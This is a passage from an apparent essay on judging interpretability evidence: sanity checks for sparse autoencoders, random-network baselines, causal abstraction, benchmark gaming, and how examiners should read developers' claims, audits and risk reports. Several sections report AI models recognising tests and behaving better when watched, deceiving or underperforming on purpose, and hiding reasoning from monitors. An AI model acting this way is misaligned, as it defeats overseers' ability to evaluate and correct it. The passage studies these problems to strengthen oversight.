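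The same is true of three other benchmarks. RAVEL tests whether a method can change one fact about a city without changing the others, for example by making a model place Paris in Japan while still having Parisians speak French. Its score averages the success rates for changing the chosen fact and leaving the others alone. DAS led on this too, scoring 75% for continents in Gemma 2, compared with 66% for individual activations and 64% for SAE features. On AxBench, as mentioned earlier, SAEs trailed simple baselines. SAEBench compares only SAEs. It tests them on reconstruction, the fit of their written descriptions, RAVEL and other tasks, and the BatchTopK and JumpReLU designs are among its leaders.

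In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested these designs on artificial activations, so they knew which features the SAEs should find. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each set of activations by adding together about 20 of them. The SAEs had room for exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once, so an ideal SAE would have learned the original directions.

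When every direction was equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a fourth design recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. When some directions were much more common than others, as some concepts are in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, and all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most common, which supports the earlier worry that an SAE could miss a rare signal in the bank's model M.

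Known-answer tests are limited because researchers can't be sure what a network has learned if they train it in the ordinary way, and if they force it to learn a given algorithm, it may not resemble networks that learn freely. Korznikov and colleagues' invented directions also occur independently of one another, unlike real concepts. A method that passes these easy cases may still fail on a frontier model, but any failure on them should be explained before anyone uses the method on one.

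### Networks with nothing to find

A check that takes less work is to apply a method to a network with random weights. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's output, failed an early version of this check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a 2018 finding by Julius Adebayo and colleagues that these maps can look plausible even after the classifier's weights are randomised. A map that mostly traces the edges in a photograph will look sensible whatever the classifier has learned.

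SAEs have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones where the feature was active. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Only a control that gave each word fresh random numbers every time it appeared scored near chance.

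The likely reason is that a word such as "serendipitous" is rare and enters the network as the same list of numbers each time. Random layers preserve enough of this for an SAE to learn a feature for that word, and "the word 'serendipitous'" then describes the feature very well. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks usually responded to one word or a few, at every layer. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. The SAEs had evidently learned different things from the two kinds of network, but the usual scores didn't reflect the difference.

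Testing only small models would have hidden the problem. Descriptions scored clearly better for trained networks than for random ones on the smallest Pythia models and in earlier work on one-layer networks, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The problem may also be specific to language, since other researchers found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess networks than from random ones.

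Korznikov and colleagues randomised the sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the network. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, keeping part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. In one version the features' directions were fixed, in another they could move only a limited distance, and in a third the patterns that activate each feature stayed random. If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has learned the right features, an ordinary SAE should score much higher than all three.

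The ordinary SAE did not beat the version with limited movement by much. It explained 85% of the variance, compared with 79% for the limited version. Its descriptions scored 0.90, compared with 0.88, and its best RAVEL score was slightly lower. But the limited version isn't very random, because it could still learn a good deal. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to about 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine near 0, but a direction that has turned that far can have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction.

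The stricter versions are better evidence, and their results are mixed. With fixed random directions, an SAE explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, well below the ordinary SAE's 0.72 to 0.74. Those two measures detect learning, but less sharply than one might hope. In another test, researchers find the single feature that best indicates a concept, such as the language of a text, and use it to classify new examples. SAEs with fixed random directions scored 0.70 on this, the same as ordinary ones. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance, so this score is very weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's own features.

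### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans using the standard methods of the time. Some regions of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability needs the same kind of statistical discipline. A researcher should treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data, with a margin of error and an explicit alternative to beat. The simplest alternative is that the result would have appeared in a random network anyway. To test this, the researcher applies the whole method to $B$ randomised copies of the network and computes

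$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high as the real network}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose M's engineer has a probe that recognises test prompts with 95% accuracy. The engineer makes 20 copies of M with random weights and trains a new probe on each, and the best reaches 91%. Then $\hat{p} = 1/21 \approx 0.048$, and M's layers probably contribute something. But they add about four percentage points, not the 45 by which the probe beats guessing. The random copies do so well because much of the difference between tests and real requests is in the words themselves.

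The same paper ran this test on BERT with 100 random copies. Probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none of the layers could be distinguished from the random copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers could be distinguished from the copies. The other layers contain information about parts of speech too, but a probe can get most of it from the words themselves. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can learn by memorising, and random copies measure how much it can get from the input. A developer who relies on a probe should therefore report both.

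Another experiment examined the claim that language models learn a map of the world. Probes were used to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the probes scored about 0.45 before the first layer and about 0.38 after random layers. The trained layers improved the fit slightly, and by the end it was clearly better than with random layers. The model had therefore learned something about geography beyond what its word representations contained, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

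Beating a random network is a low bar, and clearing it doesn't make an explanation correct. The paper's larger claim is that probes, circuit scores and interchange accuracy all have the same form. The researcher chooses a set of questions $q$ about the network, a class of permitted explanations $e$, and a measure of error $D$, then looks for the explanation with the lowest average error:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\, D\big(\text{network's answer to } q,\; \text{answer that } e \text{ gives to } q\big) \big]$$

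More data make the estimate of $L(e)$ more precise. But if several incompatible explanations share the lowest error, no amount of data about the same questions is enough to choose between them.

### Several explanations that fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit's neurons could be read as steps in a logical calculation in about 536 ways on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in all. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to the network's activations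 with perfect interchange accuracy.

The network has only 18 connections between its neurons, so many of the 85 circuits must overlap heavily. But the two algorithms are distinct, and both passed. The problem also grew quickly with network size, from a median of 38 circuit-based explanations in networks with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 in those with five. Networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer explanations, presumably because they had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so it is unknown whether the problem is better or worse there.

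Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example much like the earlier one of a model with two identical circuits. Parts A and B each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A and B are equally simple, and each has perfect faithfulness by itself. A researcher can test these explanations by setting A to 1 while X is 0. The output becomes 1, which refutes the claim that B alone determines the output. Setting B to 1 while X is 0 refutes the same claim about A, so only the explanation that includes both parts fits both results. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between competing explanations.

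Some philosophers and scientists would accept several explanations. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If M's engineer only wants to predict when M will ask for confirmation, any explanation that predicts well will do. The choice of explanation matters much more if the engineer wants to remove the behaviour or claim that nothing else in M produces it. Researchers have also published rival explanations of the same networks, as in the group-operation case described earlier.

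SAEs trained on the same model can find different features. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data but different random seeds, the numbers that set an SAE's starting values. Only about 30% of the features were the same from one seed to another. A developer who reports that "the model has a feature for deception" may therefore be describing something that appeared only because of one SAE's seed. Training several SAEs and keeping the features that recur would guard against this, but not against faults they all share, such as a preference for common concepts.

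### Matching any network to any algorithm

Interchange accuracy comes from a theory called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable affects the algorithm's output in the same way as changing the corresponding activations affects the network's. This is stricter than requiring the two to produce the same outputs, and it gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network "implements" an algorithm.

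Whether a network matches an algorithm depends on which maps between them are allowed. A concept is often spread over many neurons, so researchers transform the activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between two inputs, and transform back. DAS uses a linear map, in effect a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm with the same outputs if the map can be arbitrarily complex.

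If different inputs produce different activations, a powerful enough map can recover the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables itself. If suitable activations can also produce any of the possible outputs, then after a swap the map can compute the algorithm's new output and choose activations that make the network produce it. The map is then running the algorithm, with almost no contribution from the network.

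This also works in practice. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights for an algorithm that solves the IOI task. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. When they repeated an older experiment with more powerful maps, they no longer found the difference between layers that the original researchers had reported.

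The proof doesn't hold if only linear maps are allowed, but that restriction assumes that networks store concepts linearly, and there is good evidence that they store some in other ways. Allowing slightly more complex maps means deciding how much complexity is too much, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to do so. They did find that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on, which suggests a partial answer. A developer could fit maps of increasing complexity to the trained network and to random copies, and report how much simpler a map the trained network needs. Description length is used in a similar way for probes.

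Other proposals would restrict the maps by their meaning. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that the maps behind such results look gerrymandered, and considers whether an independent theory of what activations represent could rule them out. According to *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), measures of information alone can't do this because they show what information is present but not how the system transforms it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an interpretation without naming an algorithm. Their test could help M's engineer find out whether the retrained model still works as M did, but it would not explain how either model works.

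### Predicting something else

The last check is whether a measure's scores predict success at a task that played no part in designing the measure. The best-known failure of this check comes from research on where language models store facts. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a method called causal tracing. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added noise to the activations for "Space Needle", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations a few at a time. If restoring activations at a certain layer brought the answer back, that layer seemed important for recalling the fact.

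Meng and colleagues used these results to choose which layer to edit, and could then make the model give a different city. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether successful edits like this confirm that tracing has found where the model stores a fact. They edited many facts at many layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for that fact at that layer. When they replaced an old fact with a new one, the edit's success was almost unrelated to the tracing result, and edits often worked well at layers where tracing had found little. In one variant of the task, tracing did help to predict success, but far less than knowing which layer the researchers had edited.

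Tracing may still be right about where information about the Space Needle passes through the model. But it doesn't reliably show where an edit will work, and a successful edit doesn't establish where the fact is stored. M's engineer could make the same mistake by retraining the twelve attention heads, seeing the gap between tests and real requests disappear, and concluding that the circuit was right. The engineer should also retrain other sets of twelve heads. If that closes the gap just as well, the successful edit is no evidence for the circuit.

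AuditBench found the same kind of failure, a tool-to-agent gap in which tools that scored well on their own often did not help an investigator find the hidden behaviour.

### What happens when people optimise a benchmark

Benchmarks let researchers compare methods, but they also give researchers a score to optimise for. MIB keeps some of its test data private, with names that do not appear in the public IOI prompts, so nobody can do well by memorising examples. Goodhart's law still applies. Mueller and colleagues found that circuits scored better if the method that found them used the same kind of ablation as the benchmark. They expected this, because the circuits were then found under the same conditions in which they were tested. With the benchmark's ablation, EAP did much better on GPT-2 than it did with mean ablation, but slightly worse on the network with a known circuit.

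CPR can also give high scores to circuits that exaggerate the model's behavior. On the IOI task with Gemma 2, the highest score Arad and colleagues list is 3.20, which means the circuits' average preference for the right answer was more than three times as strong as the whole model's. Such circuits may be useful to someone looking for parts that help with the task, but they describe Gemma 2 poorly.

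The competition's results on finding an algorithm's steps are harder to judge because the entries that improved on earlier methods used non-linear maps. These maps may have found variables that linear methods miss, as MIB's designers hoped, or they may have computed some of the steps themselves, as in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. Running the same maps on random copies of the models would help distinguish these explanations, because if a map does nearly as well on a random copy, its success can't come from what the model has learned.

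Organisers could build such checks into the benchmark by scoring submitted methods on networks with known mechanisms, built after submission, and on randomised copies of the test models. A team could still raise its score by matching the benchmark's ablation or using a more powerful map, but it would also have to find mechanisms it had never seen and report none in the randomised copies.

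## Judging what a developer knows from its measurements

An examiner who has to judge a developer will rarely receive one clean measurement. A more likely file contains a probe's AUROC, two circuit scores, some feature descriptions, the results of an audit, and a summary that goes further than any of them. The examiner can work through it in five steps:

1. List the developer's claims, with the model version, behaviour and inputs that each one concerns.
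2. Match each claim to a measure that could refute it, and to a baseline.
3. Ask how much of the model the measure covered, and ask for the cases in which it failed.
4. Check whether the measure gives the right answer on networks where somebody already knows it.
5. Write a conclusion no wider than the evidence.

Listing the claims often shortens the file. If a developer writes that it has "deep visibility" into its model, no result could show this to be wrong, so the examiner should ask for a more specific claim. These are suitable measures and baselines for some common claims:

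| Claim | Measure that could refute it | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents X | A probe tested on new kinds of input | Control tasks, and probes on copies with random weights |
| These parts produce the behaviour | Circuit scores under several kinds of ablation | Random sets of parts of the same size |
| This feature means X | Tests of its description on new text, then suppression of the feature | Features with similar descriptions |
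| The model's written reasons are its real ones | Changes to factors that the reasons mention and to factors they omit | Changes of answer that happen by chance |
| We can predict what the model will do | Forecasts recorded before anyone runs it | A forecaster with only public information |
| We know which data caused a fault | Retraining without those data | Retraining without the same number of random documents |
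| The model has no mechanism for X | A search with a known miss rate | The same search on copies with X planted, and on harmless copies |

Failures are the part of the file most likely to be missing. Barez and colleagues observe that interpretability papers often report carefully selected examples, or behaviours on which a method does well, and may leave out negative results and how much the method covers. An examiner can ask how many behaviours the team tried to explain before it chose the ones in the file, because three good circuits from three attempts are much better evidence than three from forty.

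### Five dimensions of an explanation

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating mechanistic explanations on five dimensions. In this table, M's engineer applies them to the twelve attention heads that supposedly make M ask for confirmation more often in tests. The results are invented.

| Dimension | What the engineer measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Correlation between the heads' estimated importance on each prompt and the effect of ablating them | 0.9 |
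| Completeness | Share of prompts on which ablating the heads changes M's probability of asking by at least 5 points | 70% |
| Stability | Spread of the circuit's sufficiency score over five reasonable analyses | 0.24 |
| Causal validity | Sufficiency, necessity and specificity | 89%, 61%, 79% |
| Human interpretability | How much better colleagues predict M with the explanation than with a false one | 4 points |

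Attribution faithfulness is whether a method's importance scores match the effects of actual interventions. Barez and colleagues suggest reporting the average size of the error as well as the correlation, because estimates that are all four times too large still correlate perfectly with the true effects.

Completeness is how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for. Loss recovered is one measure of it, and behavioural coverage is another:

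$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of inputs } x \text{ with } |s(x)| \ge \tau}{\text{number of inputs tested}}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the change in M's behaviour on input $x$ when the engineer ablates the heads, and $\tau$ is the smallest change that counts as meaningful. The engineer's coverage of 70% depends on setting $\tau$ at 5 points. With $\tau$ at 1 point, coverage might be 95%, and at 20 points it might be 10%. Even on the 70% of prompts where the heads matter, they may not fully explain what M does.

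Stability is whether a result survives changes that shouldn't affect it, such as a new random seed, a paraphrased prompt or a slightly different setting. For settings, Barez and colleagues use

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}}{\text{average score}}$$

If five reasonable analyses give the circuit sufficiency scores of 89%, 84%, 80%, 77% and 70%, the average is 80% and the sensitivity is 19/80, or about 0.24. The 89% in the table is the best of the five, so the examiner should use the average.

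Causal validity adds specificity to the necessity and sufficiency of a circuit. Specificity compares the effect on the target behaviour $B$ with the effects on a set of behaviours $\mathcal{B}$ that includes $B$ and some controls:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(B)|}{\sum_{B' \in \mathcal{B}} |s(B')|}$$

Suppose ablating the heads closes 11 points of the 18-point gap between tests and real requests, and changes the only control, M's rate of reporting suspected fraud, by 3 points. Specificity is then 11/(11 + 3), or 79%. If the engineer added 50 more controls that each changed by 1 point, specificity would fall to 17%, and with no controls it would always be 100%. The examiner therefore needs to see the list of controls.

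Human interpretability means that people can use an explanation to predict what the model will do or fix its errors, and that different people understand the explanation the same way.

With these results, the examiner can accept that the twelve heads contribute a good deal to the gap but don't explain all of it, because 7 of the 18 points remain after ablation. A partial explanation like this would be ordinary. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

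They attach several caveats to the framework. Other metrics may suit some purposes better, and the thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis. Evaluating all five dimensions is expensive, particularly the studies with people. An explanation clear to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to a banking expert. A method can also do well on one task, such as recalling facts, but badly on another, such as reasoning. They recommend reporting all five dimensions, including unfavourable results, and call the framework a starting point.

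The framework has other gaps when used to assess developers. It grades explanations of selected behaviours, so a developer could do well on all five dimensions for one behaviour and know nothing about the rest. It has no dimension for knowledge of training. Its formulas also require parts or explanations that have already been found, so they are little help when a developer reports finding nothing.

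### A report of "no deception circuit"

Suppose a developer reports that its model has no deception circuit. Its team trained a replacement model, which uses readable features in place of neurons, and traced how those features led to answers on 5,000 prompts. The team saw nothing that looked like deception in the 30% of the computation it could follow.

The examiner should first ask what the team was looking for. A model could deceive by stating something it believes to be false, by leaving out something important or by doing badly on purpose, and it might use a different mechanism for each.

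The team also has to define what the 30% refers to. If it completely explained the computation on 1,500 of the 5,000 prompts, it can rule out deception on those prompts, provided the explanations are right. But if it explained 30% of the computation on every prompt, it can't rule out deception on any of them, because the mechanism behind the deception could be in the other 70%.

A negative result from a replacement model is harder to check than a positive one. If the team had found a deception feature, it could have suppressed that feature in the original model and looked for a change in behaviour, but it found no feature to test this way. Like an SAE, a replacement model could also leave out a mechanism that operates only rarely.

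To see how much the search should reassure anyone, suppose the examiner began with a 20% suspicion that the model has a deception mechanism. Suppose also that the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in the computation, and that the search never raises a false alarm. The chance that the mechanism exists after an empty search is then:

| Share of the computation covered | Mechanisms missed within that share | Remaining chance of a mechanism |
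|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26% | 16% |
| 30% | None | 15% |
| 90% | 26% | 8% |
| 100% | 26% | 6% |

A team that has found all ten of ten planted mechanisms could still plausibly have a miss rate as high as 26%. Even a perfect search of 30% of the model that finds nothing lowers the suspicion only from 20% to 15%, so the developer would gain more by covering more of the model than by searching the same part more carefully.

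The calculation assumes that the mechanism lies entirely inside or entirely outside the part the team examined. If the mechanism is spread throughout the model, the team might recognise it from the 30% they can see, and the search would be better than the table suggests. If the replacement model reproduces deception especially badly, the search would be worse than the table suggests.

The developer could avoid these assumptions by running an auditing game on complete copies of the model, ten with planted deception mechanisms and the others harmless. The miss rate from that game already includes anything the team overlooks outside the 30%, so the examiner shouldn't adjust for coverage again. If the team found all ten and raised no false alarms, the 6% figure would apply, as long as the planted mechanisms are as easy to find as real ones.

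Without such a game, the examiner could write: "On these 5,000 prompts, the team found no deception of the specified kinds in the 30% of the computation that it could follow in the replacement model." That wouldn't justify saying that the model is honest or has no deception circuit. It wouldn't even show that the developer understands 30% of the model, because the team would still have to show, through predictions or experiments on the original model, that it interpreted what it saw correctly.

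### How developers use evidence from inside their models

Developers mostly use evidence from activations for narrower purposes than ruling out deception, as Anthropic did when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, a technique called steering, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

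The bank's engineer could do the same to M. In Sonnet's case, the experiment gave good reason to distrust the score of 0%, but 8% is only a rough estimate of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The true rate could be higher, because steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness, or lower, because steering can itself cause misbehaviour. Ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty of these experiments, according to Google DeepMind's team. Subtracting random directions of the same size would be a natural baseline.

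The Google DeepMind team adds that Anthropic's researchers had a highly incomplete understanding of what was happening in Sonnet. So evidence from activations can improve an audit without showing that the developer knows much about its model's mechanisms.

Developers will probably need more of this evidence as models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document in which Anthropic describes the model and its tests. According to Lindsey, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. An examiner of that model should give less weight to a chain of thought that shows no problems, and ask what the developer checked in the activations.

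Risk reports make broader arguments than system cards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the chance of catastrophic harm from the company's models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February.

Anthropic's argument about misalignment has eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. None of them is that Anthropic understands how the models work. The closest is perhaps the claim that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about and that affects their behaviour generally. Anthropic gives four arguments for this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experience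 with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training these models received, and an assessment of their alignment. It says that each argument makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they don't share a weakness. If each of the four arguments would still look convincing for half of all misaligned models, and their errors are independent, all four would look convincing for only one misaligned model in 16. If they all fail for the same reason, all four would look convincing for half of them. Models that recognise tests could undermine several of the arguments at once, and Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

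### What METR accepted and what it found inadequate

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks, reviewed the misalignment argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

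So METR accepted the conclusion for a reason that has little to do with understanding the model. A model that can't do much harm is fairly safe even if nobody knows what it is trying to do, but this becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. METR had reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It thought the model could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't make obvious, but considered this unlikely. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited.

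The October review was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and didn't have the wider access that Anthropic has since promised independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing. Its comments led to minor changes but didn't alter the conclusions.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers a different risk, that AI will speed up AI research. Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded that this risk was very low, based mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this conclusion. Staff opinions may be correct, but an outsider can't check them as they could a recorded forecast.

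For the August report, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who could see it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't examine, though METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

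### Whether anyone requires developers to show understanding

No AI law or company safety framework in force appears to require developers to show that they understand the mechanisms their models have learned. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, try to make them fail, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act also requires technical documentation of the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise, which a developer can provide without looking inside the finished network. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. A developer could meet these obligations with behavioural tests and ordinary safeguards.

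Company frameworks mostly set thresholds for what models can do. Anthropic's, for example, has thresholds for automating AI research and for helping to develop biological and chemical weapons. Developers can show that a model is below such a threshold by testing its abilities, without explaining them.

A requirement that developers show they understand their AI systems would be hard to write at present. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that people are discussing how to verify and audit developers' safety claims before there is much to verify. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies do report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models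 to do well on those benchmarks. An examiner could still ask for specific claims before researchers agree on a standard measure.

### Full understanding or practical tasks

Interpretability researchers disagree about what a standard measure should reward. Leo Gao, whose work on SAEs for GPT-4 introduced the comparison with training compute, defends the goal of fully understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer watch a program's internal state. Printing one value at a time gives the programmer a few clues per experiment, while a debugger may reveal many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future models to differ greatly from current ones, and a developer who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of seeing when it will stop working.

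Gao argues, against the usual objection, that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding, and that they are nowhere near exhausting the measures they have. One is to replace a model's activations with those predicted from the written descriptions of its features, and see whether the model still performs well. Another is to test circuits by causal scrubbing or something stricter. Gao writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise. Researchers therefore use weaker measures and move to stricter ones as their methods improve.

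Gao cites, as evidence of progress, a method that trains models with very few connections. The 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in all. In the new models, circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. These circuits also pass a stricter test, in which the averages used for ablation come from all the training text instead of sentences like those in the task. But Gao's team built these models to be easy to interpret, and Gao only guesses that the method will extend to existing ones.

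A commenter on Gao's post doubts that the goal is attainable, because an AI system contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question about it with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere changes the answer. Gao could settle for explanations that are more reliable than those from other methods, but the commenter thinks backup and negative attention heads make even that difficult, and sees little difference between that aim and the practical approach. The commenter still wants much of this research to continue, because it may produce new tools and apply to very different future systems.

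Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argues for judging interpretability by success on practical tasks. The team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between an SAE's sparsity and its accuracy, and now thinks it would have learned faster by testing SAEs on such tasks. It didn't know what a smaller but still substantial error meant for an SAE's usefulness, but got clearer answers from practical tests such as detecting harmful requests, where SAE features did worse than ordinary probes. In earlier comments on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024), Gao proposed scoring SAEs by how well people can explain when each feature is active, while Nanda thought nobody knew how to evaluate an SAE's quality.

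The team's tasks don't have to be narrow. They can include finding a hidden goal or predicting the smallest prompt change that will stop a model from deceiving people. A researcher can turn almost any explanation into a task by deriving a prediction from it that could fail. The team's main example of what this approach can achieve is the Sonnet audit, in which a simple method repaired a test that had stopped working, and SAEs did no better.

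Goodhart's law applies to these tasks too. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a strategic liar. The team recommends regularly checking for ways a task could diverge from the real goal. Another commenter on Gao's post raises a problem that these checks might not solve. Developers who use an interpretability signal to correct a model give it an incentive to hide whatever the signal detects. Deeper understanding might let them fix the cause instead.

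Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards practical work. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team had mainly focused on a long-term effort to understand models' mechanisms fully, but that over the past year it had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its current work includes monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't express in words, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and studying how models think at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey favours the shift because models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable for catching problems and because recent incidents need investigating. These are good reasons to want results soon, but they don't show that full understanding is impossible.

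Some recent work is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers were wrong to think that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that shaped the earlier view, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% were. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

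testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work and thinks that at least some of it will probably transfer to the leading laboratories' models, though outsiders can't check because the architectures are private. Among Goodfire's results is that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model raised its loss by only 2.9%. With the same starting loss and conversion into training compute as in the earlier SAE example, however, that rise would make the model only as good as one trained with about half the compute.

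The choice between the two approaches depends partly on what a developer claims. If it claims that its lie detector works, success on new kinds of lies is the right test, and the examiner needn't ask for a full explanation of the model. If it claims that nothing else in its model could produce lies, it needs the stricter kind of evidence that Gao wants. According to Gao in 2025, no technique could yet score above zero on the strongest tests of this kind.
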